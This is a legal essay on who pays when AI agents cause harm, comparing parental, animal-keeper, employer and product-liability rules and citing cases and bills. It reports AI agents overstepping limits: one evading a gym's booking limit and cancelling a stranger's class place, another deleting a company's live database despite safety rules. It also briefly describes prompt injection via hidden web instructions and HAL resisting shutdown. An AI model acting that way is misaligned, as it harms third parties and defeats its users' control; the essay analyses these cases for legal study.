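Parents influence a child's character, but nobody designs a child by choosing the data it learns from or adjusting it until it behaves as a customer wants. The law on parents therefore has no rules for a designer, even though the company that trained an agent's model may have done more than anyone else to cause the harm. Lior asks who the parent of an AI system would be and lists its owner, operator, designer, trainer and programmer as candidates. A court usually knows who a child's parents are. To say who an agent's parent was, it would first have to decide who should pay for the harm, so the analogy would not help it make that decision.

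Children also take on more liability for their own actions as they grow up. Even a young child can be sued, but courts expect less of a child than of an adult. In *McHale v Watson* (1966), Australia's High Court judged a twelve-year-old who had thrown a sharpened metal rod by the standard of a boy his age and found that he had not been negligent. An adult who did the same thing would probably have been liable. An agent may become more capable with each version, but it never acquires legal duties or money of its own, so the person in charge remains responsible. Parents have to supervise a child less as the child grows up, whereas greater capability is a reason to supervise an agent more closely, because it can reach more systems and do more damage.

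The animal analogy avoids that problem, but Lior raises two others. First, nobody can say whether a given agent is wild or domestic. All agents are domesticated in the sense that people have trained them for a task, but their decisions are too opaque for us to tell which agents are safe. Second, animals have needs and desires separate from ours, while people create AI systems for human purposes. This difference matters less than she suggests, because the owner of an escaped tiger pays for exposing the neighbours to a danger they would not otherwise have faced, not for the tiger's desires. The difference in origin matters more for who else should pay, because AI agents, unlike tigers, have manufacturers who might also be liable.

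Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio also reject the analogy between robots and animals, both for liability and for moral status. According to a summary of their paper on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019), they accept that robots resemble animals in some ways, such as assisting people and attracting their affection, but think the differences are crucial. The blog's author finds some of their criticisms valid and others less so.

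Huberman objects to the comparison with wild animals. He argues that strict liability for keeping them covers activities that impose more risk than people normally accept from one another, whereas autonomous machines may reduce risk. Driverless cars should cause fewer accidents than human drivers, so it would be strange to treat them like wild animals. This argument is convincing for cars, which replace people doing the same dangerous thing, but less so for the agent in Melbourne, since a customer using the gym's app would hardly have discovered that it was possible to cancel a stranger's reservation. Whether an agent is more dangerous than what it replaces depends on its task and what it can access, so a single label for all agents would often be wrong.

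The rule about known tendencies has a different problem, because it assumes each animal has its own temperament. If one Labrador bites a postman, the owners of other Labradors learn almost nothing about their own dogs. But thousands of people can run the same AI model at once, and a tendency that appears in one copy is probably present in all of them. One free bite per agent would mean thousands of free bites for the same known fault, so it makes more sense to allow one per model. After the first incident, the developer has notice, and so does any user who has heard about it. That incident is imperfect evidence of how other copies will behave, since the same model can behave differently with other instructions and tools, and developers often replace a model within months.

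A shared tendency also creates a technical problem for claimants. For a keeper to be liable, a domestic animal's tendency normally has to be unusual for its kind. If every copy of a model looks for loopholes, a court that applied this rule literally would excuse the keeper because the behaviour is so common. Claimants could, however, rely on the reasoning in *Mirvahedy*. An agent that normally follows a site's rules but is known to look for ways round them when it meets an obstacle resembles a horse that bolts when frightened, so its keeper could be liable even though other agents do the same.

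Finally, the keeper of an agent often didn't train it. A dog's owner can train it or keep it on a lead. The man in Melbourne could limit his agent's access and tell it to ask before acting, but he couldn't retrain Claude. Anthropic could, and because it runs Claude on its own servers, it could also change or withdraw the model for everyone. A dog breeder has no such control over puppies it has sold. Animal law is therefore a reasonable guide to what users and deployers owe for the access they give an agent, but not to what a developer owes for the way the model behaves.

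### Supervision and warning signs

Two parts of these rules would still be useful without the analogy. One is the duty to supervise, which increases with what the supervisor knows. In both *Smith v Leurs* and the German file-sharing case, telling the child not to do it was enough, because the parents had no particular reason to expect disobedience. The same standard would be too lenient for an agent that is known to ignore instructions. The coding agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database despite explicit safety rules. For anyone who knows about such incidents, giving the agent a written instruction would not be enough. Reasonable supervision would mean something like withholding the permission to delete, or requiring a person's approval before the agent does anything irreversible.

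The other is stricter liability after a warning. A legislature could keep ordinary negligence for the first incident. After that, anyone who knows an agent has broken through a restriction and keeps using it with the same access would have to pay for the next harm of that kind, however careful they were. This would give people time to discover what a new system does without letting them ignore what they find. A developer could face the same rule for a model it keeps offering unchanged. In the booking case, the man's liability would then depend on whether getting round the booking limit and cancelling a stranger's place were harms of the same kind, which is a narrower question than whether he behaved reasonably.

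However, such a rule discourages users from reading their agent's logs, because a user who finds warning signs there becomes strictly liable, while one who never looks does not. The common-law test for animals partly deals with this because it also covers an owner who had reason to know of the danger. For agents, reason to know would have to include what a sensible user would have found in the logs. Checking them would be a heavy burden for someone who only wants to book a pilates class, but it is a fair one for a business that runs hundreds of agents and profits from their work.

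## The agent as an employee or representative

A business that runs hundreds of AI agents resembles an employer in some ways. It assigns their work, decides what they can access and keeps the profit. Courts have long made employers pay for harm their staff cause at work. Lawyers who make this comparison draw on two separate sets of rules, which are easy to confuse.

Vicarious liability mainly concerns damage. It makes an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of the job, however carefully the employer hired and supervised them. The law of authority mainly concerns agreements that a legal agent makes with others, which bind the principal if the principal authorised them, seemed to have authorised them, or approved them later. If a shop assistant sells a customer a ladder and then drops it on the customer's foot, the shop must honour the sale because the assistant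 had authority to sell, and it must pay for the injury because handling the stock is part of the job.

Both sets of rules apply to software only by analogy, since under the Restatement of Agency a program cannot be a legal agent.

### Was the break-in part of the job?

Huberman explains that a claimant who alleges vicarious liability must show that somebody committed a tort, that this person was the defendant's employee, and that the tort happened in the course of employment. Canadian courts distinguish employees from independent contractors by asking whether the worker is in business on their own account. They look at who controls the work, who supplies the equipment and who bears the financial risk. A plumber with a van and forty other customers runs their own business, so a householder is not normally liable when the plumber floods the flat downstairs.

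Most disputes are about whether the employee was acting in the course of employment. An employee who does the job in a forbidden way still is, unlike one who has left the job for a frolic of their own. In a 1941 Canadian case, a railway's carpenter caused an accident while driving his own uninsured car on a work errand, although the company had banned uninsured cars. The Supreme Court held the railway liable because the ban concerned how he did his work, and he was still on the railway's errand.

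Some courts go further and hold employers liable even when the employee was not trying to help them. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard seaman returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock, for no apparent reason. The ship fell against the dock, and the government had to pay. According to Huberman, the court asked whether the accident was characteristic of the activity, and sailors regularly crossing a drydock drunk are a risk of running ships. The particular act did not have to be foreseeable in the sense that negligence law requires. The government would not have been liable if the seaman had broken something in the street on his way to the ship. Canada's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Bazley v Curry*. It held a charity liable for an employee's sexual abuse of children in its residential home because the job had materially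 increased the risk of abuse.

The Melbourne agent served its user much more than the seaman served his employer. Its nearest human equivalent is an assistant who is told to get the boss into a pilates class and crosses somebody else's name off the list. The assistant gains nothing and acts only because the boss wants a place. A court would probably call that an improper way of doing the job. If the assistant had used the same access to cancel a former partner's booking out of spite, a court that looked at purpose would call it a departure from the job.

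The disputed order of events matters less here than in negligence. Even if the agent cancelled the reservation before the man asked to move up the queue, he had already given it the task of getting him into classes. The *Bushey* test gives the same result, because looking for ways around obstacles is a characteristic risk of giving an agent a goal and access to someone else's system.

Australian law would probably still block the claim. In *Bird v DP* (2024), the High Court refused to make a Catholic diocese vicariously liable for abuse by a priest because he was not its employee, and it left any extension of the doctrine to parliament. A judge bound by that decision would struggle to extend vicarious liability to software. English courts have more room to do so because they also accept relationships "akin to employment", although every case so far has involved a human.

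### What the user authorised

FKKS describes three ways an AI agent's act might bind the person behind it, the principal. Actual authority comes from what the principal has told or allowed the agent to do, which for software could mean a command, a permission setting or a habit of letting it handle certain tasks alone. Apparent authority exists when something the principal said or did leads someone else to reasonably believe that the agent may act. Ratification means accepting an unauthorised act afterwards, for example by knowingly keeping its benefits.

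In the booking case, actual authority depends on the order of events. If the man asked to be first in the queue before the agent cancelled anything, he arguably authorised whatever that required, though a human assistant could not reasonably take such a request as permission to cancel other people's bookings. If the cancellation came first, the best evidence against him is that he had already let the agent book past the gym's limit. Apparent authority does not help the displaced gym-goer, who never dealt with the agent or held any belief about its authority. The man did not ratify the cancellation, since he told the agent to reverse it, but his position would be worse if he had said nothing and attended the class.

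These rules give much more protection to people who know they are dealing with an agent. Suppose a florist tells its wholesaler that an AI agent now handles all its purchasing, but privately caps orders at 50 roses. If the agent orders 500, the wholesaler can rely on the agent's apparent authority because it didn't know about the cap.

A principal also cannot authorise an agent to do what the principal has no right to do. In March 2026 a federal court in California temporarily stopped Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, from using customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had not, and the court thought Amazon was likely to succeed under computer-misuse law. Perplexity appealed. The ruling followed an earlier decision that a website can block another company's software even when users have shared their passwords with it. On that reasoning, the man's permission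 would not have entitled his agent to change anything in the gym's system that the gym had not given him access to.

### Lior and Huberman on software without legal standing

Lior wants courts to treat AI systems as judgment-proof agents. A judgment-proof person is too poor to pay damages, so the threat of a lawsuit does not deter them. Software is an extreme case, since it owns nothing and cannot be sued. When a human worker is judgment-proof, the claimant sues the employer, and Lior would have claimants sue whoever controls the AI system. She would apply respondeat superior, the Latin name for an employer's vicarious liability.

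Her main argument is about incentives. The victim usually can't avoid harm from somebody else's AI, whereas the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system. Negligence law mostly ignores that last decision. A florist that runs its purchasing agent with reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to ask whether leaving the agent on all night is worth the risk to other shops. Making the florist liable for those accidents would give it a reason to ask.

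Lior also argues that the rival analogies reduce to that of principal and agent. Whether a court calls an AI system a product, an animal or a slave, it looks for a human guardian, keeper or owner to pay in the system's place, and that person is in effect a principal. Lior is right about who pays, but this does not establish that the person should be strictly liable. The parents in *Smith v Leurs* were responsible for a boy who presumably could not have paid, yet they were not liable because they had been careful.

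Huberman relies on fairness between the two sides. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a parked car, the driver is liable. If the same person sends a driverless van that makes the same mistake, and nobody was negligent in building or using it, the car's owner may have no claim. People could then avoid liability by having machines do their work, while still getting the benefit. Huberman would make the deployer, who may be the user or the distributor, pay for wrongs the machine commits in the course of its deployment.

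The machine would become what Huberman calls a "pure legal agent", whose acts have legal consequences for its deployer but which has no rights or duties itself. A legal agent normally has to agree to act for the principal and owes the principal loyalty. Huberman argues that these requirements are redundant for a machine that exists only to serve its deployer. On this view, they exist because human agents have interests of their own, which might tempt them to cheat, and the machine has no such interests.

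That reply fits the machines Huberman had in mind, such as driverless cars and surgical robots, better than today's software agents. Those machines cause physical damage, for which courts readily award compensation. When an agent works inside other people's booking systems, the harm it causes is usually financial, and calling it a legal agent doesn't relax the rules on recovering financial losses. Such an agent also often acts for more than one party.

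### A machine that disobeys

In *Machines Without Principals*, David Vladeck suggests that the analogy could fail when victims need it. He uses the example of HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of a spaceship's crew after they plan to shut it down. Vladeck argues that an agent who defies the principal's instructions and leaves the assigned work to pursue its own ends is no longer an agent in any conventional legal sense, so HAL was arguably acting for nobody by then. He presents this as an argument worth exploring, not as settled law. If he is right, it becomes harder to hold anyone vicariously liable as an agent's disobedience gets worse.

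But disobedience alone does not end an employer's liability. The railway paid even though the carpenter had disobeyed it. Under the Restatement, an employee's act falls outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. HAL is a less clear example than Vladeck suggests, because the computer tells the surviving astronaut that disconnecting it would endanger the mission. An employee who killed colleagues to protect the employer's project would not obviously be acting outside the scope of employment.

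Most known incidents involving AI agents are much closer to the carpenter's case than to a frolic. The agent at PocketOS broke its safety rules while trying to fix the problem it had been given, and the Melbourne agent was trying to get its user into a class. DeMott's view that users cannot rely on the frolic defence therefore seems right for ordinary malfunctions.

Holding a business liable for its agent is less clearly right when the agent starts working for someone else. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may follow them. If the florist's agent follows such instructions and sends the wholesaler's customer list to a stranger, it resembles an employee who has taken a bribe. A court that looked at purpose might excuse the florist because the agent was no longer serving the shop. A court that followed *Bushey* probably would not, since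 anyone who lets an agent read untrusted pages takes the risk that some contain hidden instructions. The *Bushey* approach suits software better because it does not require deciding what the agent intended.

### Divided loyalty

*Agents Aren't Agents*, by Inyoung Cheong and others, warns that the analogy also misleads the people who use these systems. A human representative, such as a lawyer or a literary agent, must put the client first, keep confidences and take no secret commissions. A client can sue a representative who breaches these duties. Software cannot owe such duties, and the company that supplies it often uses its terms of service to cap its liability or keep disputes out of court. Consumers who hear that they have a personal "agent" may wrongly assume that they have the same protection as a human representative's client.

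The software's design also prevents undivided loyalty to the user. The paper describes four parties that shape what an AI agent does: the one that trains the model, the one that hosts it and writes its general instructions, the one that builds the product around it, and the user who types a request. When instructions conflict, the developer's generally override the user's, partly for safety. An agent that obeyed only its user would be what other scholars call an "AI henchman", willing to break the law on command. Less loyalty to the user would also have benefited the displaced gym-goer.

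This undercuts Huberman's claim that a machine has no competing interests to suppress. Even if the machine has none, its developer does, and a shopping agent serves those interests when it favours shops that share revenue with the developer.

The paper instead proposes treating the company that provides the service as the legal agent. In its example, a new author uses an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, whose AI agents pitch books to publishers. LitAI itself is the author's representative. It can make promises and pay damages, and it should take full responsibility for what its software does. The paper rejects the compromise of treating the software as LitAI's subagent, since a subagent has to be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests above LitAI's.

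### Workday as the employers' agent

An American court has accepted a version of this idea, at least at an early stage of a case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. He was rejected every time, often within minutes. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), he sued Workday in February 2023 but none of the employers. American discrimination statutes cover employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

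In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed, which allege that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent. She reasoned that the employers had allegedly handed over part of their traditional hiring work, and that Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort workers by date of birth and filter out everyone over forty, where the employer would be making the decision with a tool that the spreadsheet's maker had supplied.

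According to FKKS, the court reasoned that Workday's AI tools could function as the employer's agent. But the defendant and alleged agent is Workday, a company that can owe duties and pay damages. The case therefore supports the view in *Agents Aren't Agents* much more strongly than it supports treating software as an employee.

An agent must be subject to the principal's control. Chang argues that Workday's customers can meet this requirement even though they cannot see how its software ranks people, because the law requires only a right of control, which a principal may rarely use. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, override a decision or end the contract. The Restatement also accepts that someone, such as a lawyer, can be an agent even if the principal has no right to direct their professional judgement. Chang would determine who is an agent by where the decision is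 really made. On this test, a supplier is an agent if recruiters could reject its software's recommendations but almost never do. If a company downloads a published model and runs it itself, the model's author is not its agent, because the company has delegated nothing to the author.

California adopted a similar rule in October 2025. Its employment regulations define an agent as anyone who carries out a function that employers traditionally perform, including through an automated decision system.

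Mobley's case is still far from a verdict. In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed people over forty to join the age claim as a group. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of the claims added later, including one that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools assess only qualifications and make no hiring decisions.

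Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse a class action on the other claims. Workday argued that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as the employer's agent. It also said that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone or that Workday was the employers' agent.

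The displaced gym-goer could not easily use Mobley's argument. The discrimination statutes make an employer's agent liable in its own right, and ordinary tort law has no equivalent rule. Even if a court called Anthropic the Melbourne man's legal agent, the gym-goer would have to show that Anthropic itself had committed a tort.

### No wrong to pass on

The comparison with employees has a more basic problem. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong, which is why the employer can in principle recover the money from the employee. Negligence is a breach of a legal duty, and software has no legal duties. The florist's agent therefore commits no tort, however badly it behaves, so strictly speaking the florist has nothing to be vicariously liable for.

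An older theory of vicarious liability would partly avoid this problem. It attributes the employee's acts, rather than the employee's liability, to the employer, and then asks whether the employer has breached its own duty. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a man who worked in a pub with his wife carelessly left a trapdoor open, and she fell through it. Wives could not then sue their husbands in tort, but the English Court of Appeal still held their employer liable. An employer can therefore be liable for the act of someone whom the victim cannot sue. But the husband, unlike an AI agent, was a person with a duty to take care, and later English judges have mostly preferred the view that the employer answers for the employee's tort.

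Huberman's solution is to ask whether the machine's outward behaviour would have been a tort if judged by the standard of a reasonable person's conduct. If a human driver who braked as late as the van did would have been negligent, the van's deployer is liable, and nobody has to decide whether the van has a mind or a duty.

The test also limits liability. Suppose the florist's agent buys the last white roses at the wholesaler, and a rival shop loses a wedding order as a result. The florist owes nothing, because a human buyer would have done nothing wrong by getting there first. If the agent instead gets the roses by cancelling the rival's order for them, the florist is liable, because a human buyer who did that would probably have committed a tort, such as deliberately interfering with the rival's contract. A rule that made owners pay for every loss their agents caused would make the florist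 liable in both cases.

Rhode Island legislators have put the test into several bills, although they would make the developer pay instead of the user. Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson proposed the first in 2025. Gu said it was for cases in which an AI system does something harmful that the user never intended (Rhode Island Legislature, *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI*, 2025). According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, the bill would have let people other than the user claim from the developer if a human taking the same actions as the system would have committed a negligent or intentional wrong, even if the developer had taken considerable care. It also included a presumption about the system's mental state, which the developer could rebut.

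The Rhode Island Legislature's 2025 text would let a developer avoid liability by proving that the system had met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The developer would also have a defence if the system had performed less well than the user expected, in a way that would not be wrongful in a person. This second defence would cover an agent that failed to find a free pilates class, but it might not cover one that threw a stranger out of a class to make room, because a person could be liable for doing that.

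A Senate committee held the 2025 bill for further study that March, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). A successor, the Rhode Island Legislature's *H 8052* (2026), would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" when an AI system's conduct would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if done by an adult of sound mind. The bill excludes defamation. ungovr's *Rhode Island* (2026) notes that the state had no comprehensive statute on AI behaviour by mid-2026.

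The test works best when a person could plausibly have done the same thing. It is easy to imagine a human assistant crossing out a name, but most people would never have found the flaw in the gym's system. A court would have to decide whether to compare the agent with an ordinary customer or with a skilled programmer, who might be expected to know better. Some agents do work that no person could, such as checking thousands of transactions a second, so no human standard of care exists for it. Driverless cars raise a similar problem. A car that avoids many of the accidents people cause may still occasionally make a mistake that no competent driver would.

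The test also supplies only the missing wrong, so the displaced gym-goer would still need a loss that a court would compensate.

### Which employer?

An ordinary employee has one employer, who sets the tasks and has the right to say how to do them. With an AI agent, different parties often fill these two roles. The Melbourne man chose the task, Anthropic's training strongly influenced how Claude did it, and the OpenClaw software gave Claude the means to act.

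Courts have dealt with this split before in cases about borrowed workers. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a firm to load a ship. The driver carelessly injured someone. The firm had told him what to lift, but the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because it still controlled how he worked the crane. In 2005 the English Court of Appeal accepted that two employers can both be vicariously liable for one worker when both are entitled to control what he does.

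Applied to the booking case, the crane decision would give limited support to treating Anthropic as the employer, because Anthropic shapes how its model works and hires it out by subscription. But the man could also tell the agent how to proceed, limit its access or stop it, and Anthropic had no say in his choice of OpenClaw. The makers of OpenClaw are even harder to describe as employers, since they gave away software that runs on other people's devices.

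Comparing the agent to a worker could even free the user from liability altogether. Someone who pays a company for an agent is rather like a householder who hires a plumber. The company supplies the equipment, decides how the work is done and profits from many customers. If it is an independent contractor, the customer is not normally liable for its wrongs. Lior and Huberman avoid this result by treating the software itself as the worker, since software is never in business on its own account. But the same arrangement can be described as hiring a worker or hiring a company, and who is liable depends on which description is chosen.

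State bills differ on who should be liable. Rhode Island's *H 8052* defines the developer as whoever trains or fine-tunes the model, so a claim like the one in Melbourne would be against Anthropic, not the user or OpenClaw. A Missouri House bill would hold responsible the owner or user who "directed or employed the AI", and the developer only for defects or proven negligence. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) opposed its state's first bill, arguing that the original developer can see and control little of what a deployer does with a model.

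That objection has some force when a developer publishes a model for others to run, but less when the developer runs the model itself and can see how customers use it. In both cases, the rules for employers are as poor a guide to what developers should owe as the rules for dog owners. A developer shapes the model's behaviour itself and supplies the same model to all its customers, much as a manufacturer sells the same kettle to many households.

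## The agent as a defective product

If the handle comes off a new kettle and boiling water scalds a guest, the guest can sue the manufacturer in most American states without proving that it was careless, even if somebody else bought the kettle. These rules help people harmed by a stranger's AI agent, who have no contract with its developer and little chance of finding out how the developer trained it. But the guest must still prove that the kettle was defective, and judges developed the tests for a defect in cases about products like kettles, cars and ladders, not software that picks its own methods.

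### Manufacture, warnings and design

Most American courts follow the three categories of defect in the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a missing screw in a kettle. The maker is liable even if it inspected its kettles carefully. A design defect, such as a handle in the path of the steam, is present in every kettle of that model. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable danger when a reasonable warning would have reduced it.

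Manufacturing defects should be rare in AI agents, since every copy of a model is identical. Still, several developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and a claimant might allege a manufacturing defect when an agent breaks those rules, because it has arguably departed from its maker's design. If a court accepted this, the claimant would not have to show that anyone could have built a better agent. But a tendency that every copy shares looks more like part of the design, even if the developer did not want it.

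Warnings do little to protect third parties. A florist who reads that a purchasing agent may cancel other people's orders can watch it more closely, but the shop whose order it cancels never sees the warning. Under the restatement, a manufacturer also cannot rely on a warning when it could reasonably have made the product safer.

Most claims about agents will therefore concern design. Under the consumer expectations test, which some courts use, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court held that jurors can use this test only when they know from everyday experience how safe a product should be, and ruled it out for a claim about how a car's wheel should hold up in a collision. People have little everyday experience of AI agents, and it soon goes out of date. The test may therefore be unavailable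 even when an agent does something no user expects, such as wiping a company's live database, as a coding assistant did at PocketOS. The test also favours products with a bad reputation, because once enough people have read about agents that delete databases, an ordinary user half expects it, and the same agent becomes less defective under the test.

Under the restatement's preferred test, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk at acceptable cost. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant need only show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Both tests are close to negligence, except that the court judges the product rather than the conduct of the people who made it.

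### An agent that asks first

Suppose a company sells a purchasing agent that never asks for confirmation, and a claimant proposes a version that pauses before any step it cannot undo. The figures below are invented, but a court would compare quantities like these.

Customers give the agent a million tasks a year, and one task in fifty includes an irreversible step, such as a cancellation or a payment. Confirming each of these steps takes the user 30 seconds. If users' time is worth $40 an hour, 20,000 confirmations cost them about $6,700 a year. Without confirmations, one irreversible step in a thousand goes wrong, causing 20 accidents a year at an average cost of $5,000 each. If users would catch 12 of the 20, the confirmations prevent $60,000 of harm, about nine times what they cost. The developer also has to write the feature, and some tasks that users wanted done overnight will still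 be waiting for confirmation in the morning. Unless those additional costs are much larger than they look, the agent that never asks for confirmation has a design defect.

An agent that asked for confirmation before every step would fail the same comparison, so a developer who rejected that design made a reasonable choice. At 30 steps a task, users would face 30 million confirmations a year. Answering them would cost users about $10 million in time, and users would soon approve the requests without reading them.

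On these figures, confirmations before irreversible steps are worth having only if the average accident costs more than about $560. A place in a pilates class is worth far less. But the same agent also makes payments and deletes files, and a court would probably weigh the design against all the foreseeable risks, not only the one that led to the lawsuit.

It is harder to say how the agent would identify an irreversible step. If the model decides, the mistake may show up only when the agent tries to reverse a permanent cancellation, as happened in Melbourne. The developer could instead write ordinary code that holds back every command to delete, cancel or pay until someone approves it. That would catch more mistakes, but it would also interrupt harmless steps, such as deleting a temporary file, and work only for commands the developer had thought of.

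Claimants will still find it much easier to propose code of this kind than a better model. To show that different training would have produced a model that doesn't look for loopholes, they would need experts, access to the developer's data and perhaps an expensive experiment. The developer could then reply that the retrained model would be worse at its job. Evidence that rival models misbehave less often would help, but claimants don't need it to propose a missing confirmation step, which any engineer can describe. Claimants will therefore tend to sue whoever wrote the software around the model, even if another company's training did more to cause the behaviour.

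### Garcia and the cases since

A claimant can use these tests only if the agent is a product. The 1998 restatement defines products as tangible goods distributed commercially, plus a few other things, such as electricity, that reach customers in a similar way. It excludes services. Most customers use a language model over the internet and pay by subscription, which looks a lot like a service.

The leading decision is about Character.AI, a chatbot app for talking to fictional characters. Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with characters on the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's two founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that the app was a service and that product liability does not apply to words and ideas.

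Earlier courts had mostly agreed with the company that words and ideas are not products. One had dismissed a claim that the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* inspired a player to stab the claimant's son. But a Florida court had allowed a claim by a person hit by a Lyft driver, allegedly because Lyft's app distracted the driver. That claim concerned a fault in the app rather than an idea it conveyed. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway drew the same distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She held that Character.AI was a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech.

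This distinction should help people harmed by agents more than it helped Garcia, who had to separate the app's design from what its characters had said to her son. An agent that cancels an order or deletes a database does harm by changing another computer system, so the claim doesn't have to be about ideas. Florida has also let injured bystanders sue manufacturers since 1976.

Judge Conway let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the technology behind the model and supplied computing services fitted to the start-up's needs. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. When one company builds an agent on another's model, a claimant has the same two grounds for suing the model's developer.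 A developer that sells the same access to everyone has probably taken no part in building the agent, so the claimant would have to show that the model was defective.

No jury or appeal court considered *Garcia*. The judge decided only that the allegations, if true, were enough for the case to continue. In July 2025 she refused permission for an early appeal, according to the National Law Review. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026.

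OpenAI and Google are contesting the same question in newer cases. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together lawsuits against OpenAI, but that title is only a label for the proceeding. OpenAI's filings there describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". In the National Law Review's view, that description would decide the product claims if a court accepted it. The publication expects the question to reach appeal courts before the end of the decade. In a separate case, Google argued in May 2026 that a chatbot's changing outputs are not a suitable subject for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

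Some of the newer cases concern victims other than the chatbot's user, which makes them closer to the typical claim about an agent. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and died by suicide. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT contributed to her death and another that it contributed to his, and both include strict liability claims. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to pause the case about Soelberg's death, but that ruling concerned the overlap between the two lawsuits.

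Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Her claims include defective design and failure to warn, according to Rinkerman. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

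Claimants can also win without proving that software is a product. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. California courts are still deciding whether such features are products, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

### What two American bills would make developers answer for

Legislators could settle the question by declaring AI systems to be products. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would do this for almost any AI system. It would make developers liable for careless design or warnings and for broken promises about what a system does. They would also be strictly liable if a system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when they sold or distributed it, even if someone misused it in a foreseeable way.

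Developers would still have several ways to avoid liability. A claimant who alleges careless design must show that there was a reasonable alternative design, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. A claimant who alleges inadequate warnings must show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. The strict liability provision contains neither requirement, but it doesn't define a defective condition, so a court might well apply the alternative design test anyway. The bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design. A developer therefore could not argue that surprising conduct was not part of its design, but claimants would also find it harder to call such conduct a manufacturing defect.

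The bill defines harm unusually broadly, including financial and reputational injury, but it lets only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers sue. A company such as PocketOS apparently could not bring its own claim, although the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports objections that the bill could stifle innovation and that unclear liability could deter start-ups. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, as Durbin and Hawley's summary confirms. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee in September 2025, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it by early January 2027.

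In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a bill for state legislatures to copy. The bill covers only general-purpose models powerful enough to cause death, serious injury or major disruption if they ran without human control. It treats the developer as the model's manufacturer and makes it liable for harmful outputs that nobody foresaw. The developer could not argue in its defence that the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. It also could not blame customers for ordinary changes, such as giving the model instructions or retraining it on their own data. It would avoid liability as manufacturer only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration caused the harm.

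The bill keeps each state's existing definition of a defect but tells courts what to consider. Courts would ask how thoroughly the developer had tested the model and whether a person could have understood, directed and stopped it in time. For a model that works interactively with a person, they would look for approval of each action. An impractical control would not by itself protect the developer from liability, so a company could not rely on confirmations too numerous for anyone to read. Developers would have to keep records for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce them.

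The AI LEAD Act would do more for people who have lost money, while the Future of Life Institute's bill would make it harder for a developer to deny a defect or shift blame to its customers. The institute's bill does not define harm, so states that deny compensation for purely financial losses could continue to do so.

### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces EU product liability rules from 1985 that did not mention software. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 made the start date a day earlier. Whether the directive covers a model released that November and updated the following January may depend on how substantially the update changed the model.

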